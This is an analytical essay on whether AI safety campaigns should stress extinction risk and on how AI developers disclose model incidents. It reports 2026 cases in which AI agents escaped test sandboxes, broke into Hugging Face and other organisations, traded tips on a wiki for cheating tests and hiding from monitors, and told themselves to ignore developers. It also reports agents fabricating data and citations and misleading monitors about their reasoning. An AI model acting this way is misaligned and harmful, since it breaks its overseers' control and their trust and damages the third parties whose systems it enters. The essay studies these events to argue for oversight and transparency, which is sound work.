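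Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophic risks rated AI as 0.28 points more capable of causing catastrophes than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25. These differences are small, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range, but they came from reading five headlines and appeared in two separate samples. When the third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the difference was 0.31, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they applied a stricter standard because testing that many will produce some effects by luck.

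People who hear a warning about extinction therefore tend to become slightly more worried about it. The Harvard audience's worry increased more on average, but its members had chosen to attend and had listened for an hour.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing a common complaint about such warnings, that speculation about extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming, for example through biased decisions or fake pornography. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Critics also think this shift in attention suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a distant disaster than the faults of their current products.

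In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The critics' argument implies the opposite, that people who read about extinction should care less about present harms. In the third experiment, the rise was only 0.12 points and could have been chance.

The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the stricter standard. This was the only sign of distraction, and it disappeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. The third experiment was not an exact repeat of the second, however, since half of its participants were British.

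The forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi concluded more cautiously that they had found no consistent evidence for it. Their experiments concern what individuals worry about, and a person can worry about two things at once. But newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees hold a limited number of hearings, so extinction could still displace other subjects there even if people remain concerned about both. Testing that would require records of what newspapers print and legislators discuss.

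In the third experiment, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Rating the end of humanity about as significant as biased software is odd, but some participants may not have pictured extinction. A ten-point scale also can't show that someone considers one outcome thousands of times worse than another.

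### Jobs and children, or extinction?

If people care more about present harms, a campaign might do better to talk about those. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They share the fear of extinction but think three years of warnings about it have failed to produce a mass movement. They suggest campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and use the resulting public demand to win rules that also reduce the risk of extinction.

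They blame the failure on three features of human psychology. People who are reminded of death tend to defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. Most people also underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve very quickly once it helps design its successors. Finally, people remember and respond to information they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

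Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It affected public opinion and policy even though nobody had lived through a full nuclear war either. They answer that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

The evidence from psychology is mostly about other subjects, such as advertising and cancer care. Studies of AI warnings give less reason for pessimism. None of the 15 Harvard newcomers who knew a little about the subject lowered their estimate of the risk after an hour-long session on extinction, and the catastrophic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people more concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.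 Their case is stronger on action, because people can believe a warning without acting on it.

Part of that case comes from a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, one of the organisations behind the paper. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment among the world's problems. Yet 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that AI matters to people mostly as part of something they already care about.

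They also cite internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the public letters and summits of 2023. Searches increased only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. This comparison is less useful than it looks, because a dramatic event will usually attract more searches than a letter on any subject.

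In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

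Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Mental health, one of the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, also scored badly. They attribute this mostly to one message, in which somebody said that an AI had been a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". The other two messages about mental health scored about average. If one poorly chosen sentence can lower a whole theme's score, three sentences may be too few to show that existential risk is a weak theme however campaigners describe it.

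The method also shows only which messages people prefer to others, so the lowest-ranked message might persuade almost as many people as the winner. The researchers wanted to learn what would make someone sign a petition or contact a representative, but the participants did neither. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern about jobs might therefore lead people to learn new skills without doing anything about AI policy.

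These results could also mean that people responded to dangers they could picture, and which dangers those are can change. The researchers tested their messages nine months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Campaigners who warn about losing control of AI can now describe a real event instead of only hypothetical ones.

### What would the new supporters demand?

Even if everyday concerns recruit more people, those people may want different laws. A government worried about jobs could pay for retraining or restrict which tasks companies may automate, and one worried about children could require chatbots to check users' ages. Companies could obey all these laws while training more capable models in private. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so laws that apply only to products on sale would not have covered them.

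A campaign that wins concessions on jobs may also lose its supporters before it has dealt with the risk of extinction. If legislators offer generous payments to workers who lose their jobs, people who joined because of jobs have reason to stop campaigning. The organisers would then have to explain that they had been worried about extinction all along, and some supporters would feel misled. Leahy and Gabe criticised AI safety groups for asking politicians for less than the groups wanted, and the same complaint would apply to a group that hid its main reason from its own members.

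The usual answer is that many measures reduce both kinds of harm. If companies are liable for damage their systems cause, they have a reason to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide and a model from hacking a hospital. Outside evaluators can test for both bias and deception. A legislator who has voted for one AI law may also find the next one easier to support.

These shared measures are worth pursuing, but they do not include the strictest ones. Protecting children from chatbots, for example, does not require limits on training frontier models. A campaign for such limits could begin with harms that people already recognise, but it would have to discuss loss of control at some point. Researchers could test this by giving one group a message about jobs and another a message about extinction, then asking both whether they supported retraining for workers, product rules or limits on training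 models. If the first group supported only retraining, campaigning on jobs would be unlikely to build support for limits on training models.

### If disaster does not come soon

By the summer of 2023, some people who worked on existential risk feared that public warnings had succeeded too early. Journalists made the danger sound urgent, and political leaders had risked some of their reputations on it. If dangerous AI was still decades away, they worried, people would see a few years of useful products and familiar harms, and by 2028 the warnings would look silly. Many would remember them the way they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on resource depletion that became a standard example of a false alarm. Experts would then struggle to be heard just as the danger became real.

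The people who raised this concern wanted the warnings to continue. But they wanted speakers to say openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and to explain that the work had to start early because it would take a long time. They also advised against picking fights with people who worked on present harms, who might look right in five years.

Others replied that even if transformative AI took another twenty or thirty years, AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would laugh at the earlier warnings. Sceptics of this reply thought that people who used impressive AI products every day without coming to harm might see AI as safe and blame the doomsayers for trying to hold back something wonderful.

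So far, events have supported the reply. Three years later, models had become far more capable, company leaders were issuing warnings too, and a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. But this does not refute the original concern, which was about what would happen if progress was slow. If progress stalls now, the warnings of 2026 could also come to look mistaken.

Vague warnings and precise ones carry different risks. Amodei wrote in September that a group of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He presented this as a possibility, but opponents will quote it if nothing similar has happened by the autumn of 2027. A warning without a date is harder to disprove, but it gives listeners less reason to act now and no way to tell whether the speaker has good judgement. A speaker can avoid part of this problem by giving a probability and saying what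 evidence would change it, though journalists may leave out the probability.

A poll about extinction cannot fully test whether warnings damage the credibility of the people who give them, because the public might accept the danger and still distrust those people. Pollsters would need to ask whether the public trusts particular scientists and campaigners, and ask again after a predicted danger fails to appear.

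### Does outreach divide the parties?

The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that talking mainly to officials and experts makes it easier to keep AI safety out of party politics. If voters split into camps for and against it, one party would become hard to work with. The party in favour would fit the subject into its ideology and neglect any danger that did not suit that ideology. The post points out that officials have dealt quietly with asteroids and biological weapons without much public demand.

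The post also considers several replies. AI may become political whatever campaigners do, because it will affect so many people's lives, and it had already begun to do so without a mass campaign. Advocates can try to speak neutrally, although the author thinks this is difficult. Quiet agreements can also be easy to undo. Voters had little to do with the 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump faced hardly any political consequences for cancelling it.

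In October 2026 ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about several risks from the growth of AI. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. The table compares this with other answers. The figures on regulation come from The Pulse of NH's fuller copy of the same article.

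| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 points |
| High risk that people will be unable to make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% | 13 points |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | 30 points |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 points |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% | 26 points |

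The gap between Democrats and Republicans on extinction is probably real. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a randomly sampled panel, with a margin of error of 2 points for the full sample, but it asked some questions of only half of them. Even if only 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans had answered the extinction question, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points.

However, the parties were no further apart on extinction than on whether AI is bad for society at all. They were almost twice as far apart on inequality, an everyday concern that campaigners might turn to instead, so moving from extinction to inequality could easily cause more division. A campaign about jobs might cause less, because most members of both parties saw a high risk to jobs.

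One poll cannot show that campaigns caused the gap between the parties. Ipsos asked these questions only once, so we cannot tell from the results whether the parties were closer together before the campaigns began. To find out, we would need answers to identically worded questions from earlier years. Even a growing gap would have several possible causes, because people were not randomly assigned to hear warnings. For example, younger people were more negative about AI than older people, and the parties' voters differ in age.

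Party leaders are another likely cause. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and many Republicans may have followed him. Among Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. If Trump had supported the warnings, the gap between the parties might have been smaller or reversed. Researchers could separate the effect of campaigns from that of politicians by showing people the same warning and randomly varying whether it came from a scientist, a Democrat or a Republican.

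Earlier research also suggests that the direction of the gap can change. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* linked conservative views with more resistance to AI. It measured ideology instead of party and used different questions, so the two results do not establish a trend. They do make it less likely that Democrats are naturally more afraid of AI.

The size of the gap depends on the question as well. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey from September in which 17% of left-wing voters and 17% of right-wing voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same forum on AI that month. Neither man is typical of his party, but they would be unlikely to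 appear together if the issue had fully divided the parties.

### Simple demands and poor laws

Campaigns have to simplify, and *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* warns that misconceptions spread easily in popular debates. The public might demand a law that sounds tough but does little, or one that makes matters worse.

The Harvard survey gives this concern some support. Newcomers became more worried and also more confident in their estimates. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.80 points among people with a little knowledge, compared with 0.30 for everyone. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. It could also mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker left people overconfident, especially as none of the experts in the room became more worried.

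The strongest popular demand in American AI politics in 2026 concerned data centres. In the October poll, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones nationally and 72% opposed one in their own community. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the main reasons people gave in a March survey were electricity costs, water use and noise. Blocking data centres could slow AI down by making computing power scarcer. But it could also move them to countries with weaker rules, and it would not make the models in existing data centres safer. People who fear extinction might join this campaign because it is popular, and could then help pass a law that has little to do with their fear.

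One reply is that voters can insist on a goal and leave the details to legislators and specialists, as they do with aircraft safety. Most Americans already agree on a sensible goal. In an Associated Press poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This is mildly reassuring, given Karnofsky's fear that warnings would encourage a race.

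This reply works only if somebody has drafted a good law, as ControlAI did in Britain. Otherwise legislators will use whatever draft is available, and companies can usually supply one. Campaigners could check whether they are spreading a misunderstanding by asking supporters what the proposed law would do. If most supporters thought, for example, that a ban on superintelligence would shut down the chatbots they use at work, campaigners would need to correct the message before the vote.

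### Organised opposition

Public campaigns may also provoke powerful opponents. Birnbaum reports that by the spring of 2026, investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman had spent tens of millions of dollars to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Safety groups cannot match that spending. If loud campaigns prompted it, quieter ones might have achieved more.

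The prospect of regulation probably drives this spending more than the way people argue for it does. A company that expects to lose billions from a law will fight it whether the idea came from a protest or a private meeting. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the AI industry's campaign groups resemble those of the cryptocurrency industry, which started spending without facing a mass movement against it.

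They also think that wealthy opposition is a reason to involve the public. When voters pay little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and the side with more money and better access has the advantage. A candidate who accepts an industry's help risks little if nobody in the district cares about AI, but that help can become an embarrassment once many voters do.

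This argument depends on voters caring enough to change their votes. It would help to compare legislators who supported similar bills in states with and without large public campaigns. If the industry spent equally against both groups, the campaigns would not explain the opposition. If it spent more where there were large campaigns, the reason might still be that the bills there were closer to passing.

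## What should AI developers tell the public about their own systems?

Campaigners can now describe AI agents breaking into a real company, but most of what they know about it comes from the agents' developer. When a model misbehaves during a test, only the developer has the full records, and only its staff know when they first noticed. Arguments about AI risk are easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can look for mistakes in them and the people who make them usually have no private evidence that critics lack.

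Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about safety failures, which can delay products, bring lawsuits and prompt legislators to act. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics see AI companies' talk of a threat to humanity as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about extinction, denied that such talk was marketing. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express fear in private. Both suspicions could be right, because a company may gain by talking about the dangers of AI in general, which makes its products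 sound impressive, while hiding a particular failure that makes it look careless. General warnings are therefore a poor substitute for facts about particular systems.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has given an unusually full chronology of the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. On 12 May an AI agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software to isolated test computers. By 26 May agents were exchanging messages there and had reached the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw some of this.

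On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, responders found signs that somebody had taken administrator control of it. The next day OpenAI privately told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

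The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and realised that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore published one day after making the connection, but eight weeks after its staff first saw agents escaping their restrictions. The break-in had not yet happened in May, but staff could have reported then that models were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the importance of the message board in early July, although staff on duty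 had identified it a week earlier. The warning was lost inside the company before anyone could decide whether to publish it.

OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour, to examine the incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, reports that OpenAI set the terms. The researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices, and their review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, who studies AI safety at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to consider how hard they can press a company without losing access to it. An outside review is better than none, but it is hard to call one independent when the company decides what the reviewers can see.

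### One company's report helps another look

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check the records of its own security tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In each, a model had reached the real internet during a test and broken into an organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, a company that worked with it on the tests, on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

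Anthropic took a week to find the cases, notify the victims and publish. But Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest case dated from April, so nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about three months. It might have taken them much longer without OpenAI's report. Other developers may have the same problem and not know what to look for, which is a strong reason to publish quickly.

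Anthropic also said how many records it had checked. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, they covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of those runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. Without the total, a reader who heard about the three break-ins could not tell whether such behaviour was common or rare. But a low rate is only partly reassuring, because developers run huge numbers of tests and a single break-in can do serious damage.

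### A wiki full of agents

The public learned about another case from outsiders. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from monitors. The site's volunteers began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted a way around the deletions. Independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

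Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the claim about executives. The company said it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared.

That explanation has some basis, since filling an unused wiki with messages did far less damage than breaking into Hugging Face. But after the July attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. The Commission may therefore have known about an American company's failure before members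 of Congress did.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, also mention a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database. They do not say when OpenAI learned of the reported breach or whom it told first, so their account doesn't show whether the company was slow to disclose it.

### OpenAI sets itself deadlines

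On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its new rules for disclosing such cases. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including some to ignore messages from its developers. In another, a model used an access key that somebody had accidentally exposed online, then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find. A third model correctly answered a question about lakes but had no source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The other cases involved hiding mistakes from users, swapping answers through a message board and sharing a workbook on a public website.

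Going by the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had known about the altered summaries for 38 days, the hidden mistakes for 69 and the lake file for 114 when it disclosed them. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that models had uploaded files without permission as early as October 2025, so OpenAI also took months to notice the uploads. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its disclosures had been "ad hoc", because it had often waited until it had several cases to publish together or a new model to release.

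The table compares the delays.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | Who heard first | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Break-in on 11–13 July | Early signs in late May; connection made on 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | Intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | 23–24 July | Victims and test partner, 27 July | 30 July |
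| OpenAI's agents and the wiki | About two months, into June | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | Possibly the European Commission | 4 September, from outsiders |
| Six further OpenAI cases | From October 2025 | At least three between 25 May and 9 August | Not reported | 16 September |

Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag a possible incident, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready to publish, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

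If the clock had started on 9 August, when OpenAI discovered the altered summaries, even the 12-day limit would have required it to publish by 25 August, about three weeks before it did. OpenAI met the shorter limit for an incident soon afterwards. On 20 September an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI had reported this by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

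But the rules are weakest for the most serious incidents. Fried and Sabin report that the slow track is mainly for complex cases involving third parties, which describes the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may publish an initial notice in such a case, but it has not promised to. Its technical staff decide what to publish, and an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders, whom the incident might embarrass. OpenAI also says it is working on ways to report incidents to the American government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. That would let someone outside the company object to a delay.

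### Did Anthropic's filing reveal anything new?

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about serious risks, so lawyers sometimes obtain facts from it that reporters could not. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering document in June, Reuters saw a version in September, and the company filed the document publicly in October (Anthropic 2026).

Wang and Soni found that roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the September draft's main body were about risks, compared with about 38 of 277 in the equivalent document from SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Anthropic said in the draft that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information. It also admitted that models may detect when someone is testing them, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. The public version described AI as posing "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity",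 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

These admissions mostly concern what could happen. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from investors who might later accuse them of hiding something, so they have more reason to include every danger than to explain how likely each one is. The draft also left out how much Anthropic spends on safety research, which would have helped readers judge how seriously the company takes the risks.

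The October filing described real events in which four models reached outside computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to somebody else's system and read a person's private data. A news agency report carried by NDTV called these failures "previously undisclosed", and Hindustan Times repeated the claim.

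The claim appears to be wrong. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins on 30 July, and Reuters reported in September that it had disclosed a fourth. Both the July account and the filing describe tests that Anthropic ran with an outside partner and that were accidentally connected to the internet. The filing does not name the victims, so outsiders cannot be certain that the cases match, but the number and circumstances fit. Anthropic's halt to some training after the incidents was also already public, since OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) had listed it by 1 September. The filing may have added details, such as the length of the sessions. It also described a separate delay of more than a month in training a new model, so that Anthropic could improve its protection against theft.

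Errors like this discourage disclosure, because they make a company that published a failure in July look in October as though it had hidden it. A public register that numbered each incident would let reporters check within minutes whether a failure had already been disclosed. It would also make it harder for a company to present an old failure as part of a new commitment to openness.

### Staff warn about models the public has not seen

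On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' unreleased models were safe to release. It cited more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions. They alleged that some of the models cheated to score well in training and gave misleading accounts of their reasoning to the people monitoring them.

Some staff thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some employees also feared executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes.

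The companies disputed little of this in public. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down even when that was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could delay its releases. OpenAI had already written on 18 November that it was holding back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time. But neither company had stopped releasing models altogether. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6.2 for professional use a week before the story appeared.

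Many news outlets repeated the story, but all relied on Axios, so the repetition adds no evidence. Axios's two dozen sources were anonymous and may not be typical of two companies that employ thousands. They may also have been more alarmed than colleagues who did not talk to reporters. But OpenAI's own disclosures in September described similar behaviour, and well over a thousand employees of frontier developers had signed their names to the July letter on pacing AI development.

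Outsiders cannot settle the matter without test results from the unreleased models. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Congress could call them to testify, which would let the public hear named witnesses answer questions. Until then, people have to decide whether to believe unnamed employees or company spokespeople.

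### What the law makes companies report

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, and that the federal government required no transparency. Two states and the European Union do require some. The table compares their rules for the largest developers with OpenAI's voluntary ones.

| Rule | Who must hear | How fast | What the public sees |
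|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer's safety framework and reports on new models, but only an anonymised yearly summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours after the developer concludes that an incident has occurred | The developer's safety framework, but not necessarily the incident report |
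| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office and national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on severity | Nothing automatically |
| OpenAI's framework | The public | Six or 12 business days, or no deadline for complex cases | A report on each case that OpenAI decides to publish |

The deadlines are fairly short, but the laws cover few incidents. Under SB 53, most "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the wiki episode or the attack on Hugging Face.

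The EU's rules reach further but have a similar gap. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An abandoned wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. OpenAI therefore exaggerated when it said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, but it was right about this kind of case.

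A model's escape from a test gives other developers an early warning they need, even if no one is hurt. Requiring reports only after injuries would be like investigating aircraft crashes but ignoring near misses. Lawmakers could instead make companies report any case, whether or not anyone is hurt, in which a model leaves its test environment, gets into a system without permission or deliberately hides its actions from the people monitoring it.

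### Protection for employees who speak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking the law. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI could take away departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice.

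Its signatories asked companies to stop using such agreements to silence concerns about risk. They also wanted an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and independent experts. If that failed, they said, employees should be free to go public without punishment, provided they did not reveal trade secrets unnecessarily.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with journalists. It also leaves out many engineers and other staff who might see a problem.

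The EU's whistleblower directive is more generous. It can protect people who go public about a breach of EU law, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger. In the United States, Anthropic's stock-market listing gives its staff some additional protection, because listed companies may not punish employees who report fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Lying to investors about a model's safety might count as fraud, but having a dangerous model would not if the company were honest about it.

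The people who spoke to Axios in November therefore probably took a real risk. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists leaks to the media among its examples of misconduct. A company has a fair interest in keeping its code and its customers' data secret, and an employee may misunderstand an alarming test result. A better law would protect any employee who reports a serious danger to a regulator, even if the company has broken no law. If the regulator did nothing within a fixed period, such as 30 days, the law would also protect an employee who warned the public.

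### What to publish at once and what can wait

Unpatched flaws are a good reason to withhold technical details, and OpenAI's policy is to handle such flaws through coordinated disclosure. But on 6 July the company could still have said that models in a test had taken control of an internal system and reached the internet. This would have given attackers very little to use, as long as the company didn't name JFrog's software or explain how the models did it.

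Victims may also need time to change passwords and work out what they have lost, and some will not want publicity. They should hear before the public does, but they should not be able to delay publication indefinitely. Anthropic notified three organisations in July but mentioned only two that it had been "able to reach". It was right to publish three days later anyway, because it could describe the incidents without identifying anyone.

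Uncertainty is a weaker reason to delay disclosure than it seems. On 19 July OpenAI knew that agents had misbehaved but had no sign of a connection to Hugging Face, so a full account that day would have missed the most important fact. OpenAI could still have published a short notice describing what it knew and saying that it was checking whether the agents had reached anyone else's systems. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and opponents will present corrections as proof of dishonesty, but waiting for certainty is riskier because outsiders may find the incident first, as they did with the wiki.

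One workable division is as follows.

| Information | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| What happened in general terms, when it happened and when staff noticed, whether it affected outsiders, and what the company has stopped | Within three business days of confirming the incident, after trying to tell the victims |
| The number of records checked, how many showed the behaviour and its likely cause | Within 30 days, with later corrections |
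| Details of the software flaw | After the repair, or after a deadline agreed with the software's maker |
| The model's messages and reasoning | After removing passwords, private data and usable attack instructions |
| Victims' names | With their consent, or when their customers need to protect themselves |

A company that wanted to wait longer should have to explain why to a regulator, who could refuse the delay. Otherwise, the company could justify months of silence by saying that its investigation is continuing.

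These rules would also help inside the company. OpenAI's staff identified the agents' message board on Saturday, 27 June. A notice would have been due by 1 July, nine days before agents found the passwords they used against Hugging Face. Somebody senior would have had to read and approve the notice, and might then have stopped the test, though the notice alone might not have prevented the attack.

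Publishing every small fault would make the serious ones harder to find, so companies could collect minor cases, such as an invented citation, in a monthly report. Even then, a developer that searches its records carefully will have more failures to publish than one that barely looks. The comparison would be fairer if each company stated how many records it checked. Legislators should also require every frontier developer to search its test records regularly, because Anthropic could not have met any deadline for reporting its April break-in while nobody at the company knew about it.

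Unreleased models need a different timetable, since the danger may exist for months without an incident. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the public does not see them. Developers could publish a shorter version every three months, disclosing whether they are using a model more capable than any they have released, whether their staff can reliably monitor it, and what result would make them stop using it. The regulator could keep the scores and test methods confidential, so rivals would learn little about how to catch up. With such reports, readers of the November story could have compared the employees' claims with the companies' signed statements.

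## How should the choice change as the public grows more worried?

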